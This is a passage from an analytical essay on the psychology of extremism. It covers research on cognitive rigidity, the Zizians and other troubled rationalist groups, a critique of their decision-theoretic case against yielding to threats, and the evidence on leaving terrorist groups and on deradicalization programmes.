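- **Need for closure** is the desire for a definite answer, whatever it is, over continued ambiguity.
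- **Dogmatism** is certainty that one's beliefs are right, together with unwillingness to revise them.
- **Cognitive inflexibility** is difficulty in switching to a new rule or way of thinking when the old one stops working.
- **Poor metacognition**, in this research, is a weak sense of when one has made a mistake.

People who are rigid in one way may be flexible in another. Someone who cannot bear an open question may happily accept a new answer if it is as definite as the old one, and a dogmatic priest may adapt quickly when the rules of a card game change. In *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs*, Deverson, Delfabbro and Balzan (2026) reviewed 43 studies, many only indirectly relevant, and consider it unclear whether different kinds of rigidity go together.

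### Seizing and freezing

Psychologists measure need for closure with a questionnaire. *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a scale that covers desire for predictability, preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. *Cognitive styles and psi* describes a shorter version, in which people rate their agreement with 15 statements such as "I dislike questions which could be answered in many different ways". Scores taken a month apart correlate at 0.79, so the differences between people are fairly stable. The need also varies with the situation, so a juror with a train to catch may want a verdict more than she usually would.

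In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), Kruglanski and Webster describe two effects of this need. People who want an answer soon "seize" on early information that provides one. They also want the answer to last, so they "freeze" on it and resist anything that would reopen the question. The order in which they hear things therefore matters a great deal. If Daniel was desperate to make sense of the footage from the war, whoever explained it to him first had a large advantage.

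Nothing in this process favours extreme answers, so something else has to explain why some people seize on them. Someone who grows up among moderates should seize and freeze on a moderate view, so a strong need for closure might even keep people out of extremist movements.

### From humiliation to certainty

Webber, Babush and colleagues (2018), in *The road to extremism*, argue that humiliation makes people unsure of themselves, which raises their need for closure. In their account, extremist ideologies then become more attractive because they offer clear-cut ways to win back respect.

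*Living on the Edge* (Moskalenko and Kruglanski, 2025) describes research that began with surveys of Islamist militants imprisoned in the Philippines and Tamil separatists imprisoned in Sri Lanka. Prisoners who had felt more humiliated or marginalized had a stronger need for closure, and both those feelings and that need were associated with more extreme political attitudes. But prison is itself humiliating and uncertain, and the most committed fighters may have felt most humiliated by their defeat, so their extremism could explain their humiliation.

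Webber and colleagues next ran experiments in which some American adults recalled being humiliated. These participants reported a stronger need for closure than the others, and people with a stronger need for closure held more extreme political views. Recalling a humiliation strengthened extreme beliefs but not moderate ones.

The experiments are good evidence that a reminder of humiliation can make people's stated opinions more extreme. They are weaker evidence that need for closure produces this effect, because the researchers manipulated only the reminder. Remembering humiliation could make people angry, and anger might make them both more impatient with ambiguity and more extreme. Need for closure would then rise along with extremism without causing it.

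A better test changes the need for closure directly. Researchers did this in a preregistered experiment in France and found that need for closure affected people's scores on measures of violent extremism. In Pakistan, the same team found that making people feel their culture was under threat raised both their need for closure and their extremism. These results support the last step of the chain Webber and colleagues proposed, though they are based on survey answers.

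### Sorting cards

Psychologists often measure cognitive inflexibility with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four cards stay on the screen, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant has to match each new card to one of the four, but nobody tells her whether to match by colour, shape or number.

Suppose the hidden rule is colour, and the first card has two red crosses. She puts it with the yellow crosses, and the computer marks this wrong. The next card has four green triangles. She tries matching by colour, puts it with the green stars, and is right. She keeps matching by colour until she has been right ten times in a row.

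The rule then changes to shape without warning. Her next card has three blue stars, and when she puts it with the blue circles, she is wrong. Everyone makes this mistake, because they can't know the rule has changed. A flexible person soon tries shape or number, while an inflexible one keeps matching by colour. The test ends after six rules (colour, shape and number, twice each) or after 128 cards.

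Zmigrod, Rentfrow and Robbins (2019), in *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes*, gave people in Britain and the United States this test and a word puzzle. In the puzzle, people see three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and try to find a word that goes with all of them ("cheese"). The Americans also listed uses for a brick and a newspaper. Flexibility on this task is measured by how many different kinds of use someone thinks of, so building a wall and building a shed would count as one.

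### Willingness to fight and die

The 304 British and 743 American participants also said how willing they were to fight for their country. More flexible people were less willing, on every task:

| Task | Correlation with willingness to fight, Britain | Correlation with willingness to fight, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Word puzzle | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Uses for objects | Not given | −0.20 |

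These correlations account for 2 to 6 percent of the variation in willingness to fight. Card-sorting scores were almost uncorrelated with willingness to die for another group member (−0.04 in Britain and −0.01 in the United States).

Zmigrod and colleagues also report that their statistical models account for about 31 percent of the variation in willingness to die. The models connect performance on the puzzles to willingness to die only through other attitudes, mainly willingness to fight, so most of the 31 percent reflects the unsurprising fact that people who say they would fight for their country also tend to say they would die for it.

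The British participants then imagined that they could save five compatriots from a runaway trolley by jumping in front of it. Those who said they would jump were no less flexible than those who said they would not. Among those willing to jump, however, the less flexible were more confident that they would really do it (r = −0.33 for card sorting). The American study did not measure confidence, so it could not check this result.

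The link with willingness to fight has other possible explanations. The card-sorting score was the overall share of correct answers, which also falls if someone never works out the first rule or stops paying attention. Solving the word puzzles takes a good vocabulary, and the researchers adjusted for education but not for general intelligence. In their favour, the number of uses that people listed for a brick did not predict willingness to fight once the model included flexibility. Zmigrod and colleagues removed only eight people, all for incomplete answers, so careless participants could also account for part of the link, as in the research on conspiracy theories.

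The outcome measure is also milder than "extremist" suggests. One of its five statements is "I would fight someone physically threatening another British person", which plenty of peaceful people would accept. Schumann, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication of the British study in *Does cognitive inflexibility predict violent extremist behaviour intentions?*, which Deverson and colleagues cite as further evidence that inflexibility is associated with support for violence.

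### Knowing when one is wrong

People can only correct a mistake if they suspect they have made one. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, tested how well people recognize their own mistakes on a task unrelated to politics. Participants briefly saw two squares filled with flickering dots and chose the one with more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71 percent of the time. Participants then rated how likely they were to be right, and earned more money if their confidence matched their accuracy.

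Suppose Ann and Ben both get 42 of 60 answers right. Ben says he is 70 percent sure of each answer. Ann's confidence averages 80 percent when she is right and 47 percent when she is wrong. Both have an average confidence of about 70 percent, so neither is overconfident, but only Ann can tell which of her answers to doubt.

In another task, participants saw more dots after choosing a square. The extra dots always favoured the correct square, so anyone who had chosen the wrong one had reason to become less confident.

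Rollwage and colleagues ran both tasks with 381 Americans and then with another 417. Participants who scored higher on dogmatism judged the dots as accurately as others and were no more confident overall. But their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right, and it fell less when the extra dots contradicted their choice. When the extra dots confirmed it, they responded much as others did.

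Each of these differences accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in dogmatism. In the second sample, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. With the more usual two-tailed test, the result for contradicting dots would have narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold. In the first sample, conservatives had also responded less to contradicting dots (a coefficient of −0.17), but in the second they barely differed from liberals (−0.02).

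Rollwage and colleagues argue that a small bias could add up as someone encounters successive pieces of evidence. In their best-fitting model, the more radical participants gained confidence in an answer simply because they had chosen it, which suggests how the bias could grow. If that also happens with political opinions, asking Daniel to take a side before he has heard the evidence would make him harder to correct. But the researchers showed participants only two sets of dots per decision, so they did not observe any bias building up over time. They also point out that resisting new information can be sensible when there is reason to distrust it. Daniel has been told that newspapers lie, which gives him a reason for distrust that the participants did not have.

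Calling these participants radicals is also misleading. Rollwage and colleagues measured radicalism by combining scores for dogmatism and authoritarianism, and one of the statements that counted most towards dogmatism was "My opinions are right and will stand the test of time". Their main finding is therefore that people who say they are always right are slightly worse at noticing their mistakes. People at both political extremes did score higher on dogmatism than those in the middle, but that result compares two sets of survey answers. A pacifist who is willing to reconsider her views could be politically radical and still score low on this measure of radicalism.

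### Questions that already contain politics

Some questionnaires on rigidity ask partly about ideology. One statement that Rollwage and colleagues used to measure authoritarianism is that abandoning tradition will prove a fatal mistake. A conservative may agree because he is conservative, however carefully he has thought about it. Another is that a revolutionary movement has the right to demand obedience from its members. Asking whether someone agrees with that is close to asking whether they support an extremist group. Answers to such statements therefore correlate with extremism partly because they measure extremism itself.

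This problem has complicated a long dispute over whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals. In 2023 Thomas Costello and colleagues combined 708 results from 187,612 people and found that the association between rigidity and conservatism varied greatly. It was more reliable for social conservatism than for economic conservatism. The dispute is mainly about left and right, so even a clear answer would not show whether people at either extreme are more rigid than moderates.

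Bowes and her opponents all accepted only one measure, which was how far people change their minds in response to evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read that university research supported each statement, and rated it again. The researchers paired statements that would please Democrats with statements that would please Republicans. In one pair, the first statement was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each participant saw only one of the two.

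People with more extreme politics changed their ratings only slightly less. In the second study, for which the researchers recruited extra people from both extremes, liberals and conservatives together moved an average of about 14 points towards the evidence. Someone one standard deviation more extreme moved about 1.2 points less. Across both studies, the differences between liberals and conservatives were even smaller and did not appear on every measure of ideology.

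Even this small difference might not be due to rigidity. Suppose a study is three times as likely to report a certain result if a statement is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, that result should raise a person's confidence in the statement from 50 percent to 75, from 90 percent to only 96, or from 10 percent to 25. Firm believers and firm disbelievers should therefore move less than undecided people, even if everyone reasons perfectly. If people at the political extremes begin with firmer opinions on these statements, they will look slightly more rigid than they are.

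Bowes and colleagues studied ordinary citizens, and they note that violent extremists could be different. Their result still counts against the idea that people with extreme opinions are generally closed to evidence, since most participants shifted their views toward it.

### Does rigidity come first?

Nearly all of these studies tested people only once. Rigid people may be more likely to become extremists, but extremism could also make people rigid, since a group that punishes doubt gives its members little practice in changing their minds. Or flexible recruits might leave early, so that the remaining members are rigid even if the average newcomer was not.

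Zmigrod and colleagues tried to test the direction of causation by comparing two models of their American data. In the first, inflexibility leads to willingness to fight, which leads to willingness to die. In the second, willingness to fight leads to inflexibility, which leads to willingness to die. The first model fitted far better, but the second would have fitted badly even if extremism does make people inflexible, because it assumed that the two attitudes are related only through the puzzle scores, which are weakly related to both.

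Brain injuries provide some evidence that changes in thinking can come before radical opinions, since the opinions did not cause the injuries. Deverson and colleagues describe research on Vietnam veterans in which damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible thinking, was associated with greater acceptance of radical opinions. But such damage affects much besides flexibility, including how people judge value. Experience may also change flexibility. The same review cites work in which good experiences with members of other groups made people more open and flexible over time, so cutting off contact with outsiders might make them less so.

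To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to test the same people before they join a movement, while they belong to it and after they leave. They would also need tasks with no political content, such as cards or dots, so that people's ideology could not affect their scores directly. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Before joining | During membership | After leaving |
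|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid people join | Future members are already more rigid than their peers | Members change little | Former members are still rigid |
| Membership makes people rigid | Future members are no more rigid than their peers | Each member becomes more rigid | Former members may become flexible again |
| Flexible people leave | Future members are no more rigid than their peers | Individuals change little, but the average member becomes more rigid | Former members are more flexible than those who stayed |

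Terrorists are too rare to study by testing people in advance. At Sageman's rate of 3 new terrorists per 100 million people a year, researchers who tested a million people would wait about 33 years for one of them to become a terrorist. High-control groups would be much easier to study. If the thousand or so people who attended the Unification Church workshops in London had taken a card-sorting test of rigidity when they arrived, Barker could have compared the hundred or so who joined with the nine hundred who did not, then tested the joiners again as they left. Such a study would show whether rigidity leads people to convert, though not whether it leads them to violence.

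## Can people argue themselves into violence?

Practice at noticing mistakes may not be enough to protect people from fanaticism. The rationalist community formed around the Sequences, a series of blog posts on clearer thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also proposed CEV. Its members prize explicit reasoning and play games that test how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Yet the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, according to Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Authorities have linked one of these groups, the Zizians, to six violent deaths.

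### The deaths and the court cases

The Zizians are named after Jack LaSota, who blogs as Ziz. *The Zizians*, a hostile warning page by the pseudonymous writer Mojave, describes how LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on the dangers of AI and tried to house people on boats to avoid high rents. She later accused leading rationalist organizations of sexual and financial crimes. In 2019 she and four others protested at a rationalist reunion, wearing masks and black robes. Police arrived with a SWAT team and a helicopter and found them unarmed.

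LaSota's circle never had more than about a dozen people, according to the British magazine New Humanist. Its members were strict vegans, and she considered animals roughly equal to humans in moral worth. She rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

By 2022 several of them were living in box trucks on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California. Two days before the sheriff was due to evict them, according to the prosecutors' account in Courthouse News, Suri Dao asked Lind to look at a leak, and someone hit him on the head. They say he woke with a sword through his body and three tenants standing over him with knives, and that he shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian, and wounded another, Alexander Leatham. Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with attempted murder, and with murder on the theory that they were responsible for Borhanian's death. By early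 2026 the court had postponed their trial several times, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

Lind survived and became the main witness, but he was killed on January 17, 2025. Prosecutors allege that Maximilian Snyder killed him to stop him from testifying. Snyder pleaded not guilty (Hopkins, 2025).

Three days later, Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Vermont. Prosecutors accuse the driver, Teresa Youngblut, of opening fire (Ramer, 2026, *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*). Agent David Maland died, and an agent shot and killed Youngblut's companion, a German trader named Bauckholt. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers question the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). The two sides were still exchanging evidence at the end of September,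 when the judge set another hearing for November 23 (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

The other two victims were Richard and Rita Zajko, who were shot at their Pennsylvania home on December 31, 2022. Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026 (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). She denies it and has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. The district attorney said there was still no "smoking gun" (Barmann, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, 2026).

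LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, but there is no report that prosecutors have charged her with any of the killings. In November 2026 she was preparing to represent herself in the federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). As of early December 2026, there is no report of a conviction for any of the killings, so any explanation of why the defendants did these things has to assume that they did them.

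### The argument for never surrendering

The Zizians' reasoning about threats starts from functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. Under this theory, people should choose a general policy instead of a single act, because others may predict their policy and respond to it. In the standard example, a box contains a fortune only if someone has predicted that you will take it and leave a smaller prize behind. People whose policy is to leave the smaller prize get rich.

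Mojave describes how the Zizians applied this to threats. In their view, someone who surrenders has chosen a policy that invites coercion, and nobody would try to coerce a person who always fights bitterly because it would not be worth it. Mojave's page discusses the 2019 protest but none of the killings, so hindsight probably did not shape this account.

The argument works in some cases. Suppose someone is thinking of blackmailing Vera. She would lose 2 by giving in and 10 by fighting, and he would lose more in a fight than he hopes to gain. If he knows that she always fights, he leaves her alone and she loses nothing, whereas she would lose 2 if her policy were to give in.

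Suppose he foresees her policy and backs off with probability *q*, and otherwise makes the demand. If her policy is to fight, she loses 10 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 2 only if *q* is above 0.8.

| Vera's opponent | Average result if she always fights | Result if she gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Always foresees her policy and backs off | 0 | −2 |
| Foresees it half the time and then backs off | −5 | −2 |
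| Cannot foresee it | −10 | −2 |
| Foresees it and comes anyway | −10 | −2 |

If fighting would probably get her killed, and she counts that as a loss of 1,000, he would have to foresee her policy and back off more than 99.8 percent of the time.

Police officers and sheriffs belong in the last row. A sheriff evicts people whether or not he expects them to give in, and if he expects a fight he brings more officers. Mojave similarly objects that the Zizians ignored differences in power. The authorities could also use the Zizians' argument, since a state that retreated whenever someone fought back would invite more people to fight. If both sides follow the argument and never surrender, each gets its worst result.

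The calculation already covers all the situations Vera's policy affects, as a Zizian might insist it should. It includes, through *q*, those in which nobody threatened her because they knew how she would react. Even under functional decision theory, she should give in wherever the table shows that fighting does worse. Her mistake is a factual assumption about opponents, so she could check every step of her logic and still not find it.

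### Taking ideas seriously

Most people who accepted a strange argument about threats would still pull over for the police. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means working out what their beliefs imply and acting on it. They also admire "agency", which means being willing to pursue a goal by unusual means or against the rules. Brennan considers the combination dangerous because someone who acts on a new theory depends on it being right, while many people have already tested what happens when you do normal things.

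Ordinary authorities might catch the error, but many rationalists distrust them. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that this distrust leads people to work things out for themselves, and that some are not good enough at it. Others look for someone who seems wiser than the experts, and so give up both society's ways of catching errors and their own. "They do outsource their thinking to others," Taylor said, "but not to the typical authorities."

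High stakes make this worse. If a person believes that AI may soon end humanity, almost any sacrifice that might help can look small by comparison. Brent Dill, who led a camp called Black Lotus at the Burning Man festival, convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed. Curing him then seemed worth any amount of their time, money and emotional energy.

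### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

For the 2025 article, Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups that included Black Lotus, the Zizians and Leverage Research, an independent research organization. Most of them insisted that their groups' beliefs were the main cause of the trouble. Scholars, by contrast, often treat an abusive group's beliefs as a cover for the threats, isolation and manipulation that control its members.

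Leverage tried to build a complete theory of psychology. In an exercise called "belief reporting", members resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and then end the relationship. Researchers later came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons". Many began to take the word literally. To decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries, members had to work around other people's beliefs about magic. The organization finally split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

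Dill taught that people are selfish and choose everything for hidden reasons. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill asked several others for their opinion and sent whoever agreed with him to talk to the objector. If each of four followers had a one in four chance of agreeing, Dill would find at least one who agreed 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). The objector would hear a friend's sincere opinion and never learn that others had disagreed.

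Groups did better when they had goals outside themselves. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house that went well, remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job. People from the troubled groups remembered ten-hour conversations about what it meant that somebody had eaten the last chip. At Leverage, a team working to launch a cryptocurrency stayed fairly healthy, while teams that spent their days examining one another's minds did not. Brennan argues that people with an outside goal can tell when they are wrong, for example when a program fails to run.

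The cause could also run the other way. Troubled people may choose to spend their days on psychology, and a group that is already falling apart has more to discuss. Black Lotus ran a large building project every year, but having an outside goal was not enough to protect it. One member who managed the project said the work had made him feel capable for the first time, yet Dill's abuse went on in the same camp. The interviewee who described how groups become absorbed in themselves did not think the Zizians were an example, though Brennan tentatively thinks they were.

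### Were the arguments an excuse?

The rival explanation is that the Zizians' circumstances led to the violence and their arguments only made it look principled. Brennan reports that most members of the troubled groups were in precarious positions, such as being mentally ill, traumatized, unemployed or barely able to pay for a place to sleep. Many were transgender, and some had been cut off by their families. LaSota urged recruits to leave the people they trusted, according to Mojave. She also taught them to try to sleep with half the brain at a time by keeping one eye open and occupied. Mojave warns that this feels like rest but isn't and, citing an unnamed source, partly blames it for a follower's suicide. Someone who has barely slept and is about to lose her home might attack her landlord regardless of her views on decision theory.

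The alleged crimes also have ordinary motives. Tenants may attack a landlord because he is evicting them, and criminals sometimes kill witnesses, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders killed a member who knew too much.

Brennan has two replies. First, the Zizians argued for their theory of threats for years before anyone died, so they did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. Second, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had little chance to control him. The first reply is stronger, although angry people may also be drawn to an argument that favours fighting. The second is weaker because Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence together in November 2024, and he may have known the group's ideas through their relationship.

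Vulnerability alone does not explain much either. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed to learn programming. He recovered and now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. His case also shows that someone can believe in a grand cause without doing harm.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A rule against giving in to threats only affects people who are threatened, and a professor with a secure job could believe in it for decades without having to act on it. The Zizians' poverty and conflicts with the law gave them many occasions to apply it. Without the rule, they might have moved their trucks and left, as most people facing eviction do.

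We can't tell from the evidence how much each part mattered. No former Zizians have come forward, and Brennan calls any account of the group speculative. That is more convincing than Brennan's other claim, that it is "unequivocal" that belief in this decision theory caused the violence. The testimony about Leverage and Black Lotus is better because it comes from people who were there. But rationalists are used to explaining what people do by what they believe, much as Buddhist converts learned to explain their past troubles in their movement's terms. Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners.

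We also can't conclude from half a dozen groups that explicit reasoning makes violence more likely, because nobody has counted how many similar groups of struggling young people went wrong without any decision theory. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than others and just have more interesting reasons for it.

### Arguments one cannot refute

Most people have some protection against clever arguments for terrible acts. Io Dodds, a journalist close to the rationalist community, described it to New Humanist as a "little alarm" that goes off when apparently logical steps lead to a morally unacceptable conclusion. Philosophy students learn to ignore the alarm during a seminar, but some Zizians may have learned to ignore it altogether.

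The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended something like this alarm in a 2013 essay on "epistemic learned helplessness". He had read unorthodox books on ancient history and found them convincing, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything in a field he did not know well, so being persuaded was little evidence that a claim was true. He thought it sensible to keep his earlier opinion even when he could not say what was wrong with the argument.

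Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose a skilled speaker convinces a listener 90 percent of the time when the conclusion is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false. Being convinced should multiply the listener's odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, which raises a probability of 1 percent to 1.1 percent. If the listener is an expert who is convinced just as often when the conclusion is true but only 5 percent of the time when it is false, her odds should be multiplied by 18, which raises the same 1 percent to about 15 percent. Long arguments need even more caution, because if each of ten independent steps is 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 35 percent.

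Alexander accepted that this policy has a downside, since people who act on strange arguments sometimes discover important things. Brennan notes that rationalists took COVID-19 seriously early on. The policy also lets people keep believing whatever they already believe. By his second year, Daniel could use it to dismiss every argument against his movement as mere cleverness that he didn't have to answer.

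A narrower rule avoids that problem. Brennan suggests that rationalists discuss "ethical injunctions", things such as murder that a person should not do even with a very good argument for them. Daniel could keep all his opinions about the war and still refuse to kill for them. The rule would occasionally forbid a justified killing, such as the assassination of a tyrant, but most people who have been sure they had found such a case were wrong.

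## How do people leave, and do they change their minds?

People can give up violence without giving up the beliefs that justified it. Researchers therefore distinguish disengagement, which is stopping extremist activity, from deradicalization, which is giving up the beliefs behind it. Deconversion is a larger change than either, since the person also loses an identity and relationships. If most people left violent movements after reconsidering the arguments, rather than because they were tired or in prison, we would have much more reason to hope that reflection can correct a fanatic.

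Former members of ETA, the Basque separatist group, left for different reasons. Kruglanski and colleagues (2014) quote several of them from interviews by Fernando Reinares, a Spanish political scientist. One felt that three years in ETA was a fair share, but added that "my way of thinking about the armed struggle hasn't changed in the least". Another was nearly forty and wanted to get married. A third had decided that a handful of killers would never win independence. A fourth read the Gospels in prison and repented. Only the fourth clearly came to think the violence had been wrong.

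It makes sense that behaviour often changes before belief. A militant's daily life is hard, because he has to hide and take orders from people he may dislike. Once he quits, he can keep the belief with little difficulty, while dropping it would mean admitting, as Clara would have to, that he hurt people for nothing.

### Eighty-seven autobiographies

The ETA interviews show that people leave for many reasons, but not how common each reason is. To find out, *Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed the autobiographies of 87 people who had belonged to terrorist groups. The books, published between 1912 and 2011, cover left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups, and describe 185 periods of involvement and 170 exits. Some of the writers had chosen to leave, while others had gone to prison or belonged to a group that collectively gave up violence.

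Altier and colleagues distinguish push factors (bad experiences inside the group) from pull factors (attractions outside it, such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty). The writers cited push factors more often. The most important were disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, quarrels with leaders or other members, boredom with daily tasks, and burnout. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29 percent of decisions to leave, and fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least common reasons.

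The 29 percent understates how often people changed their minds about something. A bomber who decides that bombs will never bring independence has revised an important belief in response to evidence, even if he still wants independence. But the evidence usually came from life inside the group and seldom from an outsider's argument. Anja Dalgaard-Nielsen's review of case studies of people leaving militant groups does describe some who left because central claims, such as the division of the world into "us" and "them", stopped making sense to them.

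In the autobiographies, people went back after about 58 percent of their exits. The 87 writers had 185 periods of involvement between them. Each writer had one first period, so the other 98 must have been returns, out of 170 exits in all.

*Returning to the Fight* (Altier, Boyle and Horgan, 2021) used the same books to study who went back to terrorism. Older people were less likely to return, and people who still held radical beliefs or had friends in terrorism were more likely to. Once the study accounted for beliefs and friends, marriage, children and work did not usually make people less likely to return, at least in the short term. So a change of belief may matter more for staying out of terrorism than for leaving it. But writers who went back may remember their beliefs as more constant than they were, because that would help explain their return.

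### How many go back?

Court records suggest that returning to terrorism is much rarer than it appears from the autobiographies. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) followed 407 people through the national criminal record. Seventy-six of them (18.7 percent) committed a new offence, and for more than half of these the first new offence was a traffic violation. Only ten committed another terrorist offence. *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* found a similarly low rate in the United States. *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, an article based on the autobiographies, reports that most of the writers who went to prison later returned to terrorism.

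| Sample | What counted as going back | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 407 people convicted of terrorism in Belgium | A new conviction for terrorism | 2.5% |
| 354 people released in the United States | Reoffending | 3.1% |
| 82 periods of terrorism that ended in prison, from autobiographies | Any return to terrorism | 64% |

The commentary *On Recidivism* (2021) objects that the autobiographies are not a representative sample, because people who returned to the fight after prison have a more marketable story than people who went home and took ordinary jobs.

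The official rates are probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. Police miss some offences, and some people move abroad. Belgium's criminal record does not show when people were in prison, so Vande Velde and Mine counted from the day of conviction, and some of the 407 may have spent much of the follow-up period in prison. An earlier version of the study, with four fewer years of data, found a rate of only 1.1 percent, but it also included people convicted in their absence, whose later crimes are harder to trace.

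Even an accurate reoffending rate would not show what former prisoners believe. A man may stay out of trouble because his group no longer exists or because the police watch him closely, and still hold all his old opinions.

### The Tamil Tigers

The best-known attempt to measure whether detained militants changed their beliefs comes from Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers fought for a separate Tamil state there until the army defeated them in 2009. The government then put almost 12,000 people through a rehabilitation programme in detention centres. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) compared 490 detainees who received the full programme with 111 who received a minimal one.

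*Review of Evidence* (Basra, 2022), a King's College London report on prison programmes, describes a minimal and a full programme for detainees. The minimal programme offered recreation, family contact and meditation. The full one added schooling, job training, psychological help and other activities. At the start and end of a year, detainees answered five questions about support for violent extremism and eleven about shame, humiliation and insignificance, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. Support for extremism fell more among those in the full programme.

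A second study compared 179 people who had completed the programme with 144 Tamils who had never belonged to the Tigers. The former detainees were less extreme, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and other differences. Former detainees who had stayed friends with other ex-fighters were more extreme than those who had not.

Webber and colleagues, who include Kruglanski, credit the programme with giving detainees a new way to matter. Their explanation fits significance quest theory, but the full programme differed from the minimal one in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate this effect. Assignment to the two groups was not random. The programme excluded the Tigers' senior leaders, and those who completed it received a presidential pardon. The Tigers had also just lost the war, so there was no armed movement left to support.

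The conditions of the survey are a more serious problem. The Tamil advocacy site Ilankai Tamil Sangam, in *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, points out that staff were present while detainees answered. It cites a United Nations report that named eight of the centres as places where torture or sexual violence occurred. It also says that one of the study's co-authors had led the programme and another had advised it. The site is partisan, but *The Treatment of Former Combatants in Post-War Sri Lanka* (Satkunanathan, 2018) also documents abuses, based on interviews with former detainees, their families and lawyers. Many detainees may also never have been extremists, since the government itself counted only 1,351 who had been leaders or heavily involved in operations.

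Both groups were in detention, so fear does not easily explain why the full programme had the larger effect. But people who attended more classes had more chances to learn which answers the staff wanted. In the second study, fear could explain the whole difference, because many released detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received surprise visits at home. This gave them more reason than their neighbours to hide any sympathy for the Tigers. So although the detainees' answers changed, we don't know how many of them changed their minds.

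### Do programmes work?

The Sri Lankan study is still among the best of its kind. Basra reviewed 34 studies of prison programmes for violent extremists and called the evidence "very poor". None was a randomized trial, and at most four had any comparison group. Basra also found no reliable way to tell whether a prisoner is hiding what he believes. In French assessment units, staff felt pressure to find something dangerous about each inmate. Inmates responded by managing their behaviour, for example by shaking hands with female staff to avoid seeming fundamentalist.

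Programmes outside prison have similar problems. *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (Maiberg, 2026) notes that only about half of practitioners in Europe and North America assess their clients' progress with standard tools or criteria. The review *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* found that most programmes describe their psychological help too vaguely for anyone to copy it.

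Some governments have tried to argue prisoners out of their beliefs. Yemen began holding theological debates with jihadist detainees in 2002 and offered early release to those who took part. About 500 men were released after admitting that they had misunderstood Islam, but so many returned to militancy that the government cancelled the programme in 2005. Their admissions are poor evidence that they had changed their minds, since admitting error could earn them early release. Some may also have returned to militancy because Yemen didn't give them the help it had promised after release.

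Arguments from a group's own leaders may work better. The leaders of Egypt's Islamic Group decided that their armed campaign was failing and renounced violence in 1997. They then toured the prisons and talked at length with their followers, without security officials in the room. According to one account, none of the 15,000 to 20,000 released members returned to violence, but Basra considers this hard to verify. Nguyen's account of echo chambers would predict the difference between the two countries, because the Egyptian prisoners heard the case against violence from people they already trusted. But the Egyptian authorities also stopped torturing and executing the group's members, which may explain part of the difference.

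Programmes for young people face another difficulty because young people's views change anyway. In *Away from violence*, Miconi, Zambelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 574 high-school students in Quebec twice, about a year apart, and sorted them into six groups by their attitudes to violent and peaceful activism. Only 12 percent of those who began in the "pro-violence" group were still in it at the second survey. About 24 percent had moved to the non-violent group and another 24 percent to a group that strongly supported both kinds of activism, so leaving the pro-violence group did not always mean rejecting violence.

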